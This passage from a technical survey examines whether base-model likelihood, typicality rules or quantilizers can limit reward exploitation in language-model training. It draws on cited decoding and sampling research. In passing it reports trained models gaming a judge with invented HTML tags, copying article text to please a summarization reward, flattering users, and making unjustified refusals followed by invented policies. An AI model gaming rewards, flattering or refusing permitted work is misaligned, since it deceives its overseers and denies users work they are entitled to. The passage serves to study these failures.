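| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Sampling without truncation | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

A cap of 2.6 nats per token would exclude much of the text sampled without truncation, which often turned into gibberish, and admit roughly half of the human text. The loops would also pass, because they fall far below the cap. Lowering the cap would exclude the human text long before it excluded the loops.

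Loops also become more likely as they continue. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones, the model gave the phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. Models repeat more than people do even when predicting a single token. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), 62% of a language model's next-token predictions had already appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49% of the tokens humans had written.

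An average can also hide a bad passage among predictable ones. If a policy pads its answer with repetitive loops at 0.4 nats per token, a cap of 2.5 nats on the average still allows about a fifth of the answer to be tokens with a probability of one in 50,000. A cap on the average therefore doesn't reliably exclude even gibberish if including some raises the reward.

### Penalizing surprisal

Instead of a hard floor, a developer could subtract an amount proportional to surprisal from the reward. This resembles a KL penalty but behaves very differently. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

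KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[S(y)] − H(π)

where E[S(y)] is the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the base model and H(π) is the policy's own entropy. A KL penalty therefore charges for unlikely outputs and gives some of the charge back for variety. A penalty on surprisal alone gives nothing back, so the objective becomes

E[r(y)] − β E[S(y)]

With a surprisal penalty, the objective is the average of r(y) − βS(y) over the policy's outputs. The policy maximizes it by always producing whichever output has the highest r(y) − βS(y). If all outputs earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is the base model, while the best policy under a surprisal penalty always produces the base model's most probable output (the mode).

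The toy model shows how abrupt this is. Suppose again that any completion containing "goblin" earns one point. At β = 0.5, the surprisal penalty makes "a small error" the best output, and the policy never writes "goblin". At β = 0.4, "a small goblin" is the best output, and the policy writes nothing else. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, "goblin" appears in 45% of outputs. That share changes smoothly with β.

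Between the two lies a family of sharpened distributions. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that using the base model's log-probability as the reward, with a KL penalty, leads to the power distribution:

π_α(y) = π₀(y)^α / Z_α

Here Z_α makes the probabilities sum to one, and α is the ratio of the objective's weight on surprisal to its weight on entropy. At α = 1, the distribution is the base model's. As α grows, it concentrates on the mode. In the toy model, "a small error" makes up 73% of outputs at α = 1, 96% at α = 2 and 99.95% at α = 4.

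### The inadequacy of the mode

Penalizing surprisal can do harm because it favors the most probable output, which for translation models is often the empty string. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute the most probable translation exactly, even though there are far too many possible translations to check one by one. Their search abandons a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far, since adding tokens can only lower its probability. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English–German model, and the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, it was nearly always empty.

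Beam search gave good translations because it failed to find the most probable translation under the model. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search, which does find the most probable translation, scored 2.1. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were only slightly longer than that minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the length brought translations to about the right length, but exact search still scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, slightly below the 37.0 of beam search without the division.

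*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfect model could have this problem, which Stahlberg and Byrne attributed to a poor model. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, but a tiny fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs, such as an empty string. Each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10^(−31). If even one example in a trillion is bad, each bad output is far more probable than any good abstract. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly therefore has a bad output as its mode, although sampling from it would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion draws.

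The same paper extended exact search to LLaMA-7B, with 1,000 instructions as prompts. The mode was empty for 70.7% of them. Two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions had empty modes for only 16% and 7.7%, but had other bad modes, such as a fragment of the prompt. The prompts with empty modes were mostly open-ended, which fits the argument, since the probability is spread over more good answers when a question is open-ended. If Yoshida and colleagues are right, larger models won't remove the problem, though cleaner training data and fine-tuning can reduce it.

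A model's mode, its single most likely output, can be very unrepresentative of its distribution. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations per sentence from models for several language pairs. For Nepali and Sinhala text from outside the training domain, the distinct translations in each set of 1,000 together covered less than 1% of the probability on average. The beam search output appeared among the samples for fewer than one sentence in ten. The empty string, when it appeared at all, made up about one sample in 1,000. In most cases the samples matched human translations in length and word choice better than beam search did. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is close to arbitrary and that the problem is searching for it. But their evidence doesn't favour plain sampling either, because a single sample scored worse on average than the beam search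 output.

Very likely text can be poor even when length is held constant. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, each exactly 30 tokens long. The texts covered a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of −58.09, or about 1.9 nats of surprisal per token, and then fell, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap. One sensible continuation of a sports article had a log-probability of −74, while a continuation that repeated the prompt had −14.

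The curve has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues found for reward models, and the explanation may be similar. Likelihood is a proxy for quality, and it stops tracking quality well when it is optimized enough.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sampling from the power distribution while discarding every sample more probable than the peak. Raters still liked the results less than those of any other method at the same level of diversity. One reason may be that probabilities vary so much between prompts. The cutoff removed almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half the samples for others. Any fixed floor or ceiling on an output's total probability has this problem.

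### Sharpened sampling

On reasoning problems, favouring likely outputs often helps a great deal. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) sampled approximately from the power distribution with α = 4, without training or a checker. The method writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything from there on. It then accepts the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is. Repeating this moves the draft towards text that is likely as a whole.

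The power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to sharpen a model, which raises next-token probabilities to a power separately at each step. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the two possible outputs have total probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and after B they have 0.25 each. Lowering the temperature leaves the first choice at 50–50. The power distribution with α = 2 gives A a 58% probability, because A leads to the most probable complete output. In reasoning, this should help a model avoid steps that look natural but lead to poor results.

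Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 49.6% to 74.8%. Low temperature alone reached 69.0%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO on similar problems reached 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that GRPO had not trained on, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. Power sampling required generating about nine times as many tokens. Later methods are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026), which samples many partial outputs in parallel, was between 7 and 40 times faster, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

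These results seem to conflict with the idea that likely text is bad text. They fit earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model's output on reasoning that was already likely under the base model. From that evidence, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, infers that among a model's answers to one prompt, the likelier ones tend to be correct more often. In Karan and Du's own experiments, answers from a model trained by GRPO also clustered where the base model's likelihood was highest.

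Part of the reconciliation is that modes, the most probable outputs, are robust to one kind of noise and fragile to another. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample contains ten mistakes, and only one in about 38,000 has none, yet the most probable version of a story has none, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Mathematical slips are probably similar, since each step can go wrong in many individually rare ways, and sharpening suppresses them all. But sharpening amplifies a bad output that is always the same, such as an empty answer.

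The other part is that these methods sharpen less than their formula implies. Talwar and colleagues found that after 64 tokens, only about eight of Power-SMC's 64 partial outputs still carried much weight. The method was effectively picking the most likely candidates from a small pool, whatever the value of α. A cruder procedure keeps the 4 most likely of 16 partial outputs every 64 tokens and duplicates them. It did about as well, scoring 70.0% on MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

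They then trained models to match the power distribution itself. An instruction-tuned Qwen model improved to 78.4% on MATH500, the best result of any method they tried with it. The base model collapsed into answers so short that they could not report a score. Stahlberg and Byrne had found the same bias toward short outputs seven years earlier in a much older model, and here it appeared once the training targeted the distribution accurately. Karan and Du's samples had not shown this bias. They averaged 679 tokens, against 600 for ordinary sampling, which makes sense if the sampler never got very close to its target.

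Talwar and colleagues also compared scoring finished outputs by average and by total log-probability. Among the base model's low-temperature answers, choosing the one with the highest average gave 67.2% on MATH500. Choosing the one with the highest total gave 62.6%, no better than picking at random. The difference was at most about one point for the two instruction-tuned models, probably because they have learned when to stop.

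Sharpening can also hurt when an application needs several answers. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined it with majority voting, which draws several solutions and takes the most common final answer. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Suppose three solutions with probability 0.15 each lead to the right answer, one with probability 0.25 leads to a wrong answer, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over other solutions. Without sharpening, the right answer wins the vote, 45% to 25%. At α = 4, the wrong solution gets about 72% of the probability, because sharpening raises each solution's probability to the power α before the votes are added up.

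Yang and colleagues also show that the same α changes the distribution by very different amounts on different problems. For α close to 1, the KL divergence from the base model is approximately

KL(π_α ‖ π₀) ≈ ½ (α − 1)² Var[S(y)]

where the variance is over the base model's own outputs for that problem. If those outputs vary widely in surprisal, perhaps because they vary in length, even mild sharpening moves the model a long way.

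These experiments support moderate sharpening as a way to get better answers to problems with one right answer. None of them involves a separate proxy reward that the model could exploit, so they don't show that likelihood would limit exploitation of a flawed reward. The collapse into short answers suggests that likelihood itself becomes a flawed reward when a model optimizes it hard enough.

### The unreliable tail

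Truncation is better justified than sharpening because a model's errors matter most among its least likely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the unreliable tail. There are tens of thousands of them, each with a tiny probability, but their combined probability is too high. If 1% of the probability at each step goes to tokens that make no sense, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and each one gives the model a stranger context to continue from.

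Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, trace the excess probability to standard training, which maximizes the probability of the training text. The penalty for giving a real example almost no probability is enormous, so a model learns to spread its probability widely, including over corrupted text that nobody would write. In the gradient, each example's weight is one divided by the probability the model gives it, so the least probable examples have the most influence.

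*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues) gives a theorem that explains why cutting off the tail of low-probability tokens works. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a fraction f. If a token could never occur in real text, the true probabilities of the other tokens sum to 1, so the model gives them at least 1 − f in total and has at most f left for the impossible token. Keeping only tokens with a predicted probability above f therefore excludes every impossible token.

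The condition is demanding. For a floor of 1%, the model must never underestimate any token's probability by more than 1% of its true value, and real models surely miss by more than that for some tokens. If the model sometimes underestimates by half, the guarantee needs a floor of 50%, which is nearly greedy decoding. So the theorem explains the principle better than it justifies any setting people use. Finlayson and colleagues also note that if the model gives a bad token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the bad one and keep the good one. A token's true probability is its frequency in human text, so the guarantee covers anything people sometimes write, including insults, errors and lies.

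Truncation changes the base model very little by itself. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens by at most a factor of 1/0.95, which adds at most about 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token. Any large change comes from optimizing within the tokens that remain.

### Reinforcement learning under a threshold

In 2022, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues introduced natural language policy optimization (NLPO), which adds nucleus truncation to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used. Before sampling each token, NLPO uses a second model to rank the possible next tokens and sets the policy's probability to zero for any token outside that model's top-p. Their main aim was to make exploration easier, since most of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is useless at any given point. They reported more stable training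 and better results than with ordinary PPO. They also kept a KL penalty.

NLPO ranks tokens with a copy of the policy that it updates at regular intervals, so the set of admissible tokens changes with the policy. If a rewarded habit makes some token more likely, the next copy ranks that token higher, and competing tokens may drop out of the set. Resetting the reference model for a KL penalty creates the same problem. Using a frozen base model would keep the ranking independent of what training has rewarded, but it would also exclude good tokens that the base model ranks too low.

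Even when the base model is frozen, the probability it assigns to each token depends on what the policy has already written. For example, Ackermann and colleagues' models exploited a judge with invented HTML tags. A base model rarely puts such a tag in an answer to an arithmetic problem, so a strict token floor would probably block the first one. If one did get through, each further tag would pass more easily, because phrases tend to become more likely as they are repeated.

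Most fluent exploits don't need a loophole to pass a likelihood threshold. The news summarizer of Ziegler and colleagues, which copied almost all its sentences from the article, would pass nearly any threshold, because language models give copied text very high likelihood. Flattery can pass too, since it is ordinary English. The unjustified refusals that Liu and colleagues observed might begin with "I", as many helpful answers do, and the usual wording of a refusal is highly predictable once it has begun. A strict enough threshold might still catch the invented policies that followed.

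A threshold also places almost no limit on how often the policy produces an allowed output. With a cap of c nats on an output's total surprisal under the base model, the policy can make an allowed output up to e^c times as likely as the base model does. An ordinary 200-token passage has a surprisal of about 500 nats, so any cap that allows it also allows the policy to produce that exact passage every time, about 10^217 times as often as the base model would.

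## Typical-set sampling

A likelihood threshold sets a minimum probability but no maximum, so it accepts the loops and stock phrases to which a model assigns the highest probability. Typical-set sampling also sets a maximum, because it accepts an output only if its surprisal is close to the base model's entropy.

For outputs of n tokens, with S(y) for surprisal and H for the base model's entropy, the typical set contains every y with

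|S(y)/n − H/n| < ε

where ε is the half-width of the band, in nats per token.

The most probable output can fall outside the typical set. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of 20 flips is all heads, with a probability of about 0.0008. Any particular sequence with 14 heads and 6 tails is about 161 times less likely. But there are 38,760 such sequences, and the sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads together account for about 53% of the probability. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses this example but misprints the probability of 20 heads as 0.08.

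The entropy of the 20 flips is 12.2 nats. A sequence with 14 heads has exactly that surprisal, while one with 20 heads has only 7.1 nats. Sequences with 13 to 15 heads lie within 0.85 nats of the entropy, or about 0.04 nats per flip. With 2,000 flips, a band of the same width per flip covers 1,300 to 1,500 heads, and only about one sample in a million falls outside it.

This is an instance of a general theorem, the asymptotic equipartition property. The probability that a sample falls inside the band approaches one as samples get longer, however narrow the band is. The set then has roughly e^H members, each with a probability of roughly e^(−H). *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) reviews the standard version, which assumes that the rules for the next symbol don't depend on its position and that one long sample reveals all the statistics of the process. A language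 model that can end its text breaks the second assumption, because nothing else can follow the end.

The theorem also applies only to long outputs, so typicality means very little for one-word answers. The toy model that completes "The fault is" has an entropy of 0.98 nats, and its outputs have surprisals of 0.32, 2.51, 4.71 or 6.91 nats. None of these is within half a nat of the entropy, so allowing only outputs within that range would exclude everything the model can write.

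### A band that moves with the text

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version that holds for practical language models. It replaces the fixed centre H/n with the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model sampled from while writing that particular text. At each step, the expected surprisal of the next token equals the entropy of its distribution, whatever the model wrote before. The differences between surprisal and entropy therefore average out over a long text. For example, if a token's surprisal has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the average surprisal over 1,000 tokens is usually within about 0.08 nats of the average entropy.

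The drawback is that the band now moves with the text. In a repetitive loop, the model is almost certain of each next token, so both the entropy and the surprisal are close to zero, and the loop counts as typical. In gibberish, the model's predictions spread out and both numbers are high, so it counts as typical too. Because nearly every long sample passes, good or bad, the theorem is a plausible basis for detecting machine-written text, one of the uses Mudireddy and colleagues propose, but a poor one for judging the text's quality.

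A band with a fixed centre would exclude the loops that Holtzman and colleagues measured, because the loops have far lower surprisal than human text. It would also exclude good text that is predictable, such as a familiar quotation or routine code.

### Locally typical sampling

Meister and colleagues apply typicality to each token instead of to the whole output. They were motivated by psycholinguistic findings that speakers avoid words that carry either very much or very little information in context. In human-written text from three generation tasks, the surprisal of each word did tend to be close to the entropy of the model's prediction at that point.

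Locally typical sampling has one setting, τ, the share of the probability to keep. It chooses each token as follows:

1. Compute the probability of every possible next token and the entropy of that distribution.
2. For each token, take the absolute difference between its surprisal and the entropy.
3. Sort the tokens by this difference, smallest first.
4. Keep tokens from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to at least τ.
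5. Discard the rest, scale up the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they sum to one, and sample.

Suppose one token has a probability of 30% and 70 others have 1% each. The entropy is 3.59 nats. The common token's surprisal differs from the entropy by 2.38 nats and each rare token's by 1.02 nats, so with τ = 0.2 typical sampling keeps 20 of the rare tokens and drops the common one. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.2 would keep only the common one. When the model is confident about the next token, the two methods keep the same tokens.

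Sampling this way doesn't guarantee that the whole output is typical. For the biased coin, heads has a surprisal of 0.36 nats, tails 1.20, and the entropy of one flip is 0.61. Heads is closer to the entropy, so with any τ up to 0.7 the rule keeps only heads, and 20 flips always give 20 heads. Meister and colleagues prove that, for independent tokens, if every token's surprisal is within ε of the entropy, the output's average surprisal is too. But their sampling rule fixes the amount of probability kept and lets ε vary. For the coin, ε is about 0.25 nats per flip, six times the width of the band that holds 13 to 15 heads.

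For the human evaluation, crowdworkers rated 200 stories and 200 news summaries per method, with five workers rating each output. The stories came from GPT-2 Large and the summaries from BART, a smaller model, each fine-tuned for its task. Workers used a 1-to-5 scale to score stories for fluency, coherence and interest, and summaries for fluency and relevance. The table shows the average scores, which have standard errors of about 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries.

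| Method | Stories | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Sampling without truncation | 4.13 | 4.29 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.31 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | – | 4.35 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.32 |

The advantage over plain sampling is about one standard error on each task, even with the better τ for that task. The raters also scored the human stories below most of the machine-written ones, so their scores may not be sensitive enough to separate good methods. The top-rated story setting, τ = 0.2, scored lowest of all the methods tried on an automatic measure of similarity to human text. The benefit was clearer for repetition, which stayed near the human level for most values of τ, whereas many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling were too repetitive.

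### Entropy drift

A model's typical set differs from that of human text, and the gap grows as outputs get longer. This difference resolves what Ahmed and Singh call the typical set paradox, which is that steering samples towards the model's typical set seems pointless if nearly every long sample already falls in it.

A language model learns to predict each token from human-written context, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own output, mistakes included. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text (3.2 nats per token), while the entropy of its own long outputs corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2 (4.1 nats). The 200-token passages of Holtzman and colleagues show a similar but smaller gap, with 2.5 nats per token for human text and 3.1 for plain samples.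 A narrow band around such a model's own entropy would therefore exclude much human writing.

Better prediction doesn't necessarily close the gap. Let ε now be the average KL divergence per token between human text and the model, T the length of the output and M the size of the vocabulary. After mixing in a tiny amount of uniform noise to keep every probability above zero, Braverman and colleagues show that the gap per token is at most

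√(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

This bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 1/T, a divergence of only one nat over the whole output, because it then exceeds log M, the largest entropy a token can have. Their example is a model that matches human text except that, at each of T words, it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. Its total divergence is about one nat however long the text is, yet on average 37% of its words are random.

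Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether larger models drift less, using base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They had each model continue Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. On the two kinds of prose, the gap shrank with roughly the 0.05th power of model size, so larger models drifted almost as much as small ones. On code, it shrank faster, with a power of about 0.3.

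Cao and colleagues suggest that a model goes off track when it produces something it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of producing such an item falls with the number of training examples m as m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely lowers the probability. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3, close to the measured value. This match rests on only three datasets, and the researchers call for tests on more before anyone relies on it.

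Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy, too far in the largest models, and makes the models worse at predicting human text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) similarly describes alignment training as sharply concentrating a model's probability near the start of its outputs. The reference model in reward training is usually instruction-tuned, so its typical set probably contains text more predictable than human writing, whereas a raw text predictor's contains more erratic text. A developer who wants outputs typical of human writing therefore can't simply use the entropy of whichever model is available.

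### Looking ahead to correct the drift

Ahmed and Singh try to correct the drift with a decoding method called EPIC. It multiplies the probability of each candidate token by exp(−αh), where h is the entropy of the next few tokens if the model chooses that candidate. Developers fit α by minimizing the model's prediction error on held-out text or on outputs from a larger model. A positive α favours tokens that lead to predictable continuations, and a negative α favours those that lead to varied ones. Estimating h for every token in the vocabulary would be too slow, so the method uses upper and lower bounds on h to rule out most candidates. Ahmed and Singh calculate that it then needs only about four estimates per step.

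In their experiments, ChatGPT-5 compared each method's outputs with those of min-p sampling. EPIC won 58% of the comparisons on stories and 56% on news summaries. Top-k won 54% and 49%, and nucleus sampling won 51% and 52%. Locally typical sampling won 43% and 49%, so it looks no better here than in the earlier human ratings.

On a sample of GSM8K mathematics problems, EPIC scored 85.4%, greedy decoding 79.3%, and locally typical sampling at most 74.4%. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/82, so the sample probably had 82 problems, in which case EPIC answered five more correctly than greedy decoding.

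Ahmed and Singh describe the method as suppressing both repetition and gibberish, but a single α can't directly do both. The factor exp(−αh) either always rises or always falls as h increases, so a positive α that discourages gibberish also makes repetition more attractive. The method matches the average entropy, and a mixture of loops and nonsense could have the right average. It presumably worked in these experiments because the drift was mostly in one direction and α was small, at most 0.2.

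### Typicality as a limit on optimization

None of these decoding methods optimizes a separate reward. If a typicality rule were used to constrain training, it would filter outputs one at a time. It would restrict a reward-seeking policy much less than one might expect from the theorem, because an output can be typical without resembling the base model's samples, even though nearly all of those samples are typical.

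In the coin example, suppose a reward favours sequences with all the heads first. Fourteen heads followed by six tails is exactly as probable as any other sequence with 14 heads, so it lies in the middle of the typical set. A policy that always produces it passes the filter, although the base model would produce it only about once in 202,000 tries. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is 12.2 nats, the full entropy of the 20 flips.

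Typicality constrains only average surprisal, which a policy can match in many ways. The padded answer described under likelihood thresholds mixes loops with very improbable tokens, and its average surprisal is almost exactly that of human text, so it would fall within a band around that average. Meister and colleagues say that natural language avoids offsetting predictable tokens with improbable ones in this way. Their token-by-token rule would block most of the improbable tokens, but it wouldn't break a loop, because inside a loop the most predictable token is also the locally typical one.

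A more serious weakness is that a kind of behaviour can be very rare even though each output that exhibits it is typical. Suppose the base model shows some behaviour C in a fraction δ of its outputs. For any output y that shows it,

S(y) = log(1/δ) + S(y | C)

where S(y | C) is the output's surprisal among outputs of that kind. If these outputs are otherwise as varied as ordinary ones, their surprisal is higher by just log(1/δ). For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, this is 6.9 nats. The surprisal of ordinary 200-token passages varies by about 35 nats from sample to sample, if each token again contributes a standard deviation of 2.5. A band that admits most of the base model's outputs must be at least that wide, and it would fail to register even a behaviour that occurs less than once in 10^15 outputs.

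Typicality is therefore no better than a likelihood threshold at stopping most fluent exploits, such as flattery and unjustified refusals.

The lower edge of the band helps against exploits that are unusually predictable. A fixed band around the surprisal of ordinary summaries might well exclude the copied summaries that Ziegler and colleagues' model produced, whereas a likelihood threshold would admit them. A band that follows the model's entropy through the text would probably admit them too, because that entropy also drops while the model copies.

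### Reward against base likelihood

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, ask how reward relates to base likelihood among the typical outputs of a trained policy. They start from the formula for the tilted policy, which in logarithms is

−log π*(y) = S(y) − r(y)/β + log Z

For outputs that are typical of the trained policy, the left side is close to that policy's entropy, H(π*). Rearranging gives

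r(y) ≈ β [S(y) + log Z − H(π*)]

Everything in the brackets except S(y) is constant, so each additional nat of surprisal under the base model corresponds to β more reward. If two outputs are equally likely under the trained policy, the one that is less likely under the base model must have a higher reward.

The typical set in this argument consists of collections of outputs. Tan and colleagues average the surprisal of N independent samples from the trained policy. The probability that this average differs from the policy's entropy by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of a single output's surprisal. An individual output's surprisal need not be close to the entropy, because some outputs are much more likely than others.

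They tested the relation on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on human preferences for helpfulness. They generated 50,000 answers under 25 combinations of truncation method and temperature, and drew large collections from the answers for each combination. Average reward and average log-probability under the base model had a correlation of −0.93 across collections, but the rank correlation across individual answers was +0.38. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend among individuals reverses when group averages are compared.

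The −0.93 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it mostly reflects differences among the 25 combinations. Each collection had 200,000 draws, so collections from the same combination are nearly identical. Higher temperatures gave answers that were less likely under the base model and had higher reward. The experiment measured quality by the reward model's score, so it doesn't show whether the answers with higher reward were actually better.

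Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the trade-off to lower the reward when a model has overfitted to it. However, moving outputs back towards text that is likely under the base model would sacrifice legitimately earned reward along with reward gained by exploitation. Surprisal is also a crude way to detect exploitation. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward corresponds to 10 more nats of surprisal, but ordinary 200-token passages already vary by about 35 nats.

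### Typicality masks in reward training

There is very little direct evidence on typicality during reward training. The closest thing to a test is *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a Stanford student project by Qian, Xu and Dupenloup. They worked with NLPO, an algorithm that uses a nucleus mask to restrict which tokens a policy may choose during training. They replaced that mask with several others, including Meister and colleagues' typicality rule with τ = 0.2. The policy was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It continued film reviews by 40 tokens, and its reward was a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how positive the text was.

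After 450 training steps, the locally typical mask gave a reward of 0.845 and a perplexity of 73.5. PPO without a mask did better on both, with a reward of 0.919 and a perplexity of 46.8. The nucleus mask gave a reward of 0.982 and a perplexity of 64.4. Mirostat did worst on both measures, with a reward of 0.678 and a perplexity of 106.1. It steers the surprisal of the text towards a fixed target, so it comes closest to a band on the whole output.

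The higher perplexity suggests that these policies got a lower reward because they learned worse, not because they exploited the reward less, but Qian and colleagues had no separate measure of true reward to check this. They chose the settings for each mask on an artificial task, writing increasing numbers, and suspect that the more complicated masks needed more tuning.

As in NLPO, the masks came from a copy of the policy. The students updated this copy every 100 steps, so the results don't show how well a mask from a frozen base model would work. A better experiment would combine such a mask with a known flaw in the reward, like the bonuses that Wang and colleagues planted, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

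## Quantile-style selection

A quantilizer limits how often a policy can produce an output, whereas likelihood thresholds and typicality rules let it produce the same permitted output every time. It ranks the base model's outputs by proxy reward and samples from the best-scoring fraction q, in the same proportions as the base model. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 paper about agents that choose among actions, where the base distribution might be human actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper*, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

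For an output y, the quantilizer's distribution is

π_q(y) = π₀(y) / q if y is in the best-scoring fraction q, and 0 otherwise

An output that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. At q = 1, the quantilizer is the base model. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that always picks the best output the base model can produce.

Suppose again that "goblin" earns one point in the toy model that completes "The fault is". A quantilizer with q = 0.5 writes "goblin" in 20% of its outputs, twice as often as the base model. With q = 0.1, every output contains the word, but still only 1% of outputs are "one little goblin".

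### A ceiling on hidden cost

Let c(y) be the hidden cost of an output, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and suppose it is never negative. The main property of quantilizers takes two lines to prove:

π_q(y) ≤ π₀(y) / q for every y

E_q[c] = Σ π_q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y) c(y) = E₀[c] / q

Quantile-style selection makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base model, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base model's. That limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. It holds even if designers don't know which outputs are harmful.

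Suppose the proxy scores of the base model's outputs are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. As in the earlier example, the proxy overrates one output by 100 points, and the base model produces that output once in ten thousand samples.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
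| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.4 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Fairly mild selection, of about the top fortieth, gives the best guarantee. With stricter selection, the proxy score rises slowly while the possible harm grows in proportion to 1/q.

Quantilizers use only the ranking of the rewards, so an extreme score has no extra effect. Whether the proxy gives the bad output 4 points or 4 million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it at most 1% of the time. Under a KL penalty, the size of the score strongly affects how often the model produces that output.

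A ceiling on how much more likely a policy can make any output also deals with the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied. In the example where the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, one policy made the highest-scoring outputs a million times as likely with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. A ceiling of 100 rules that policy out. The quantilizer with the same ceiling (q = 0.01) has an average proxy reward of about 7 and a KL divergence of log(1/q), or 4.6 nats. A policy can therefore have a very small KL divergence from the base model while making some outputs vastly more likely.

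The ceiling protects against rare disasters much better than against common faults. If a base model flatters users in one answer in ten, and flattery raises the score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may flatter them every time.

### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no other kind of policy offers a better guarantee if the hidden cost is never negative and designers know only that its average under the base distribution is at most k.

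If a policy's largest probability ratio is m, then in the worst case all the hidden cost falls on the output with that ratio, whose cost is k divided by its base probability. The policy's expected cost is then mk, so limiting the worst case means limiting the largest ratio. Among policies whose ratios don't exceed m, the one with the highest proxy reward gives the best-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows, until there is no probability left to assign. That policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/m, and its expected true reward is at least E_q[r] − k/q.

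A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, since keeping a policy close to a safe one is familiar from the KL penalty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the appeal differently, saying that designers can specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it. They do have to trust the base distribution as a whole, and it is not obvious how they would get a trustworthy one.

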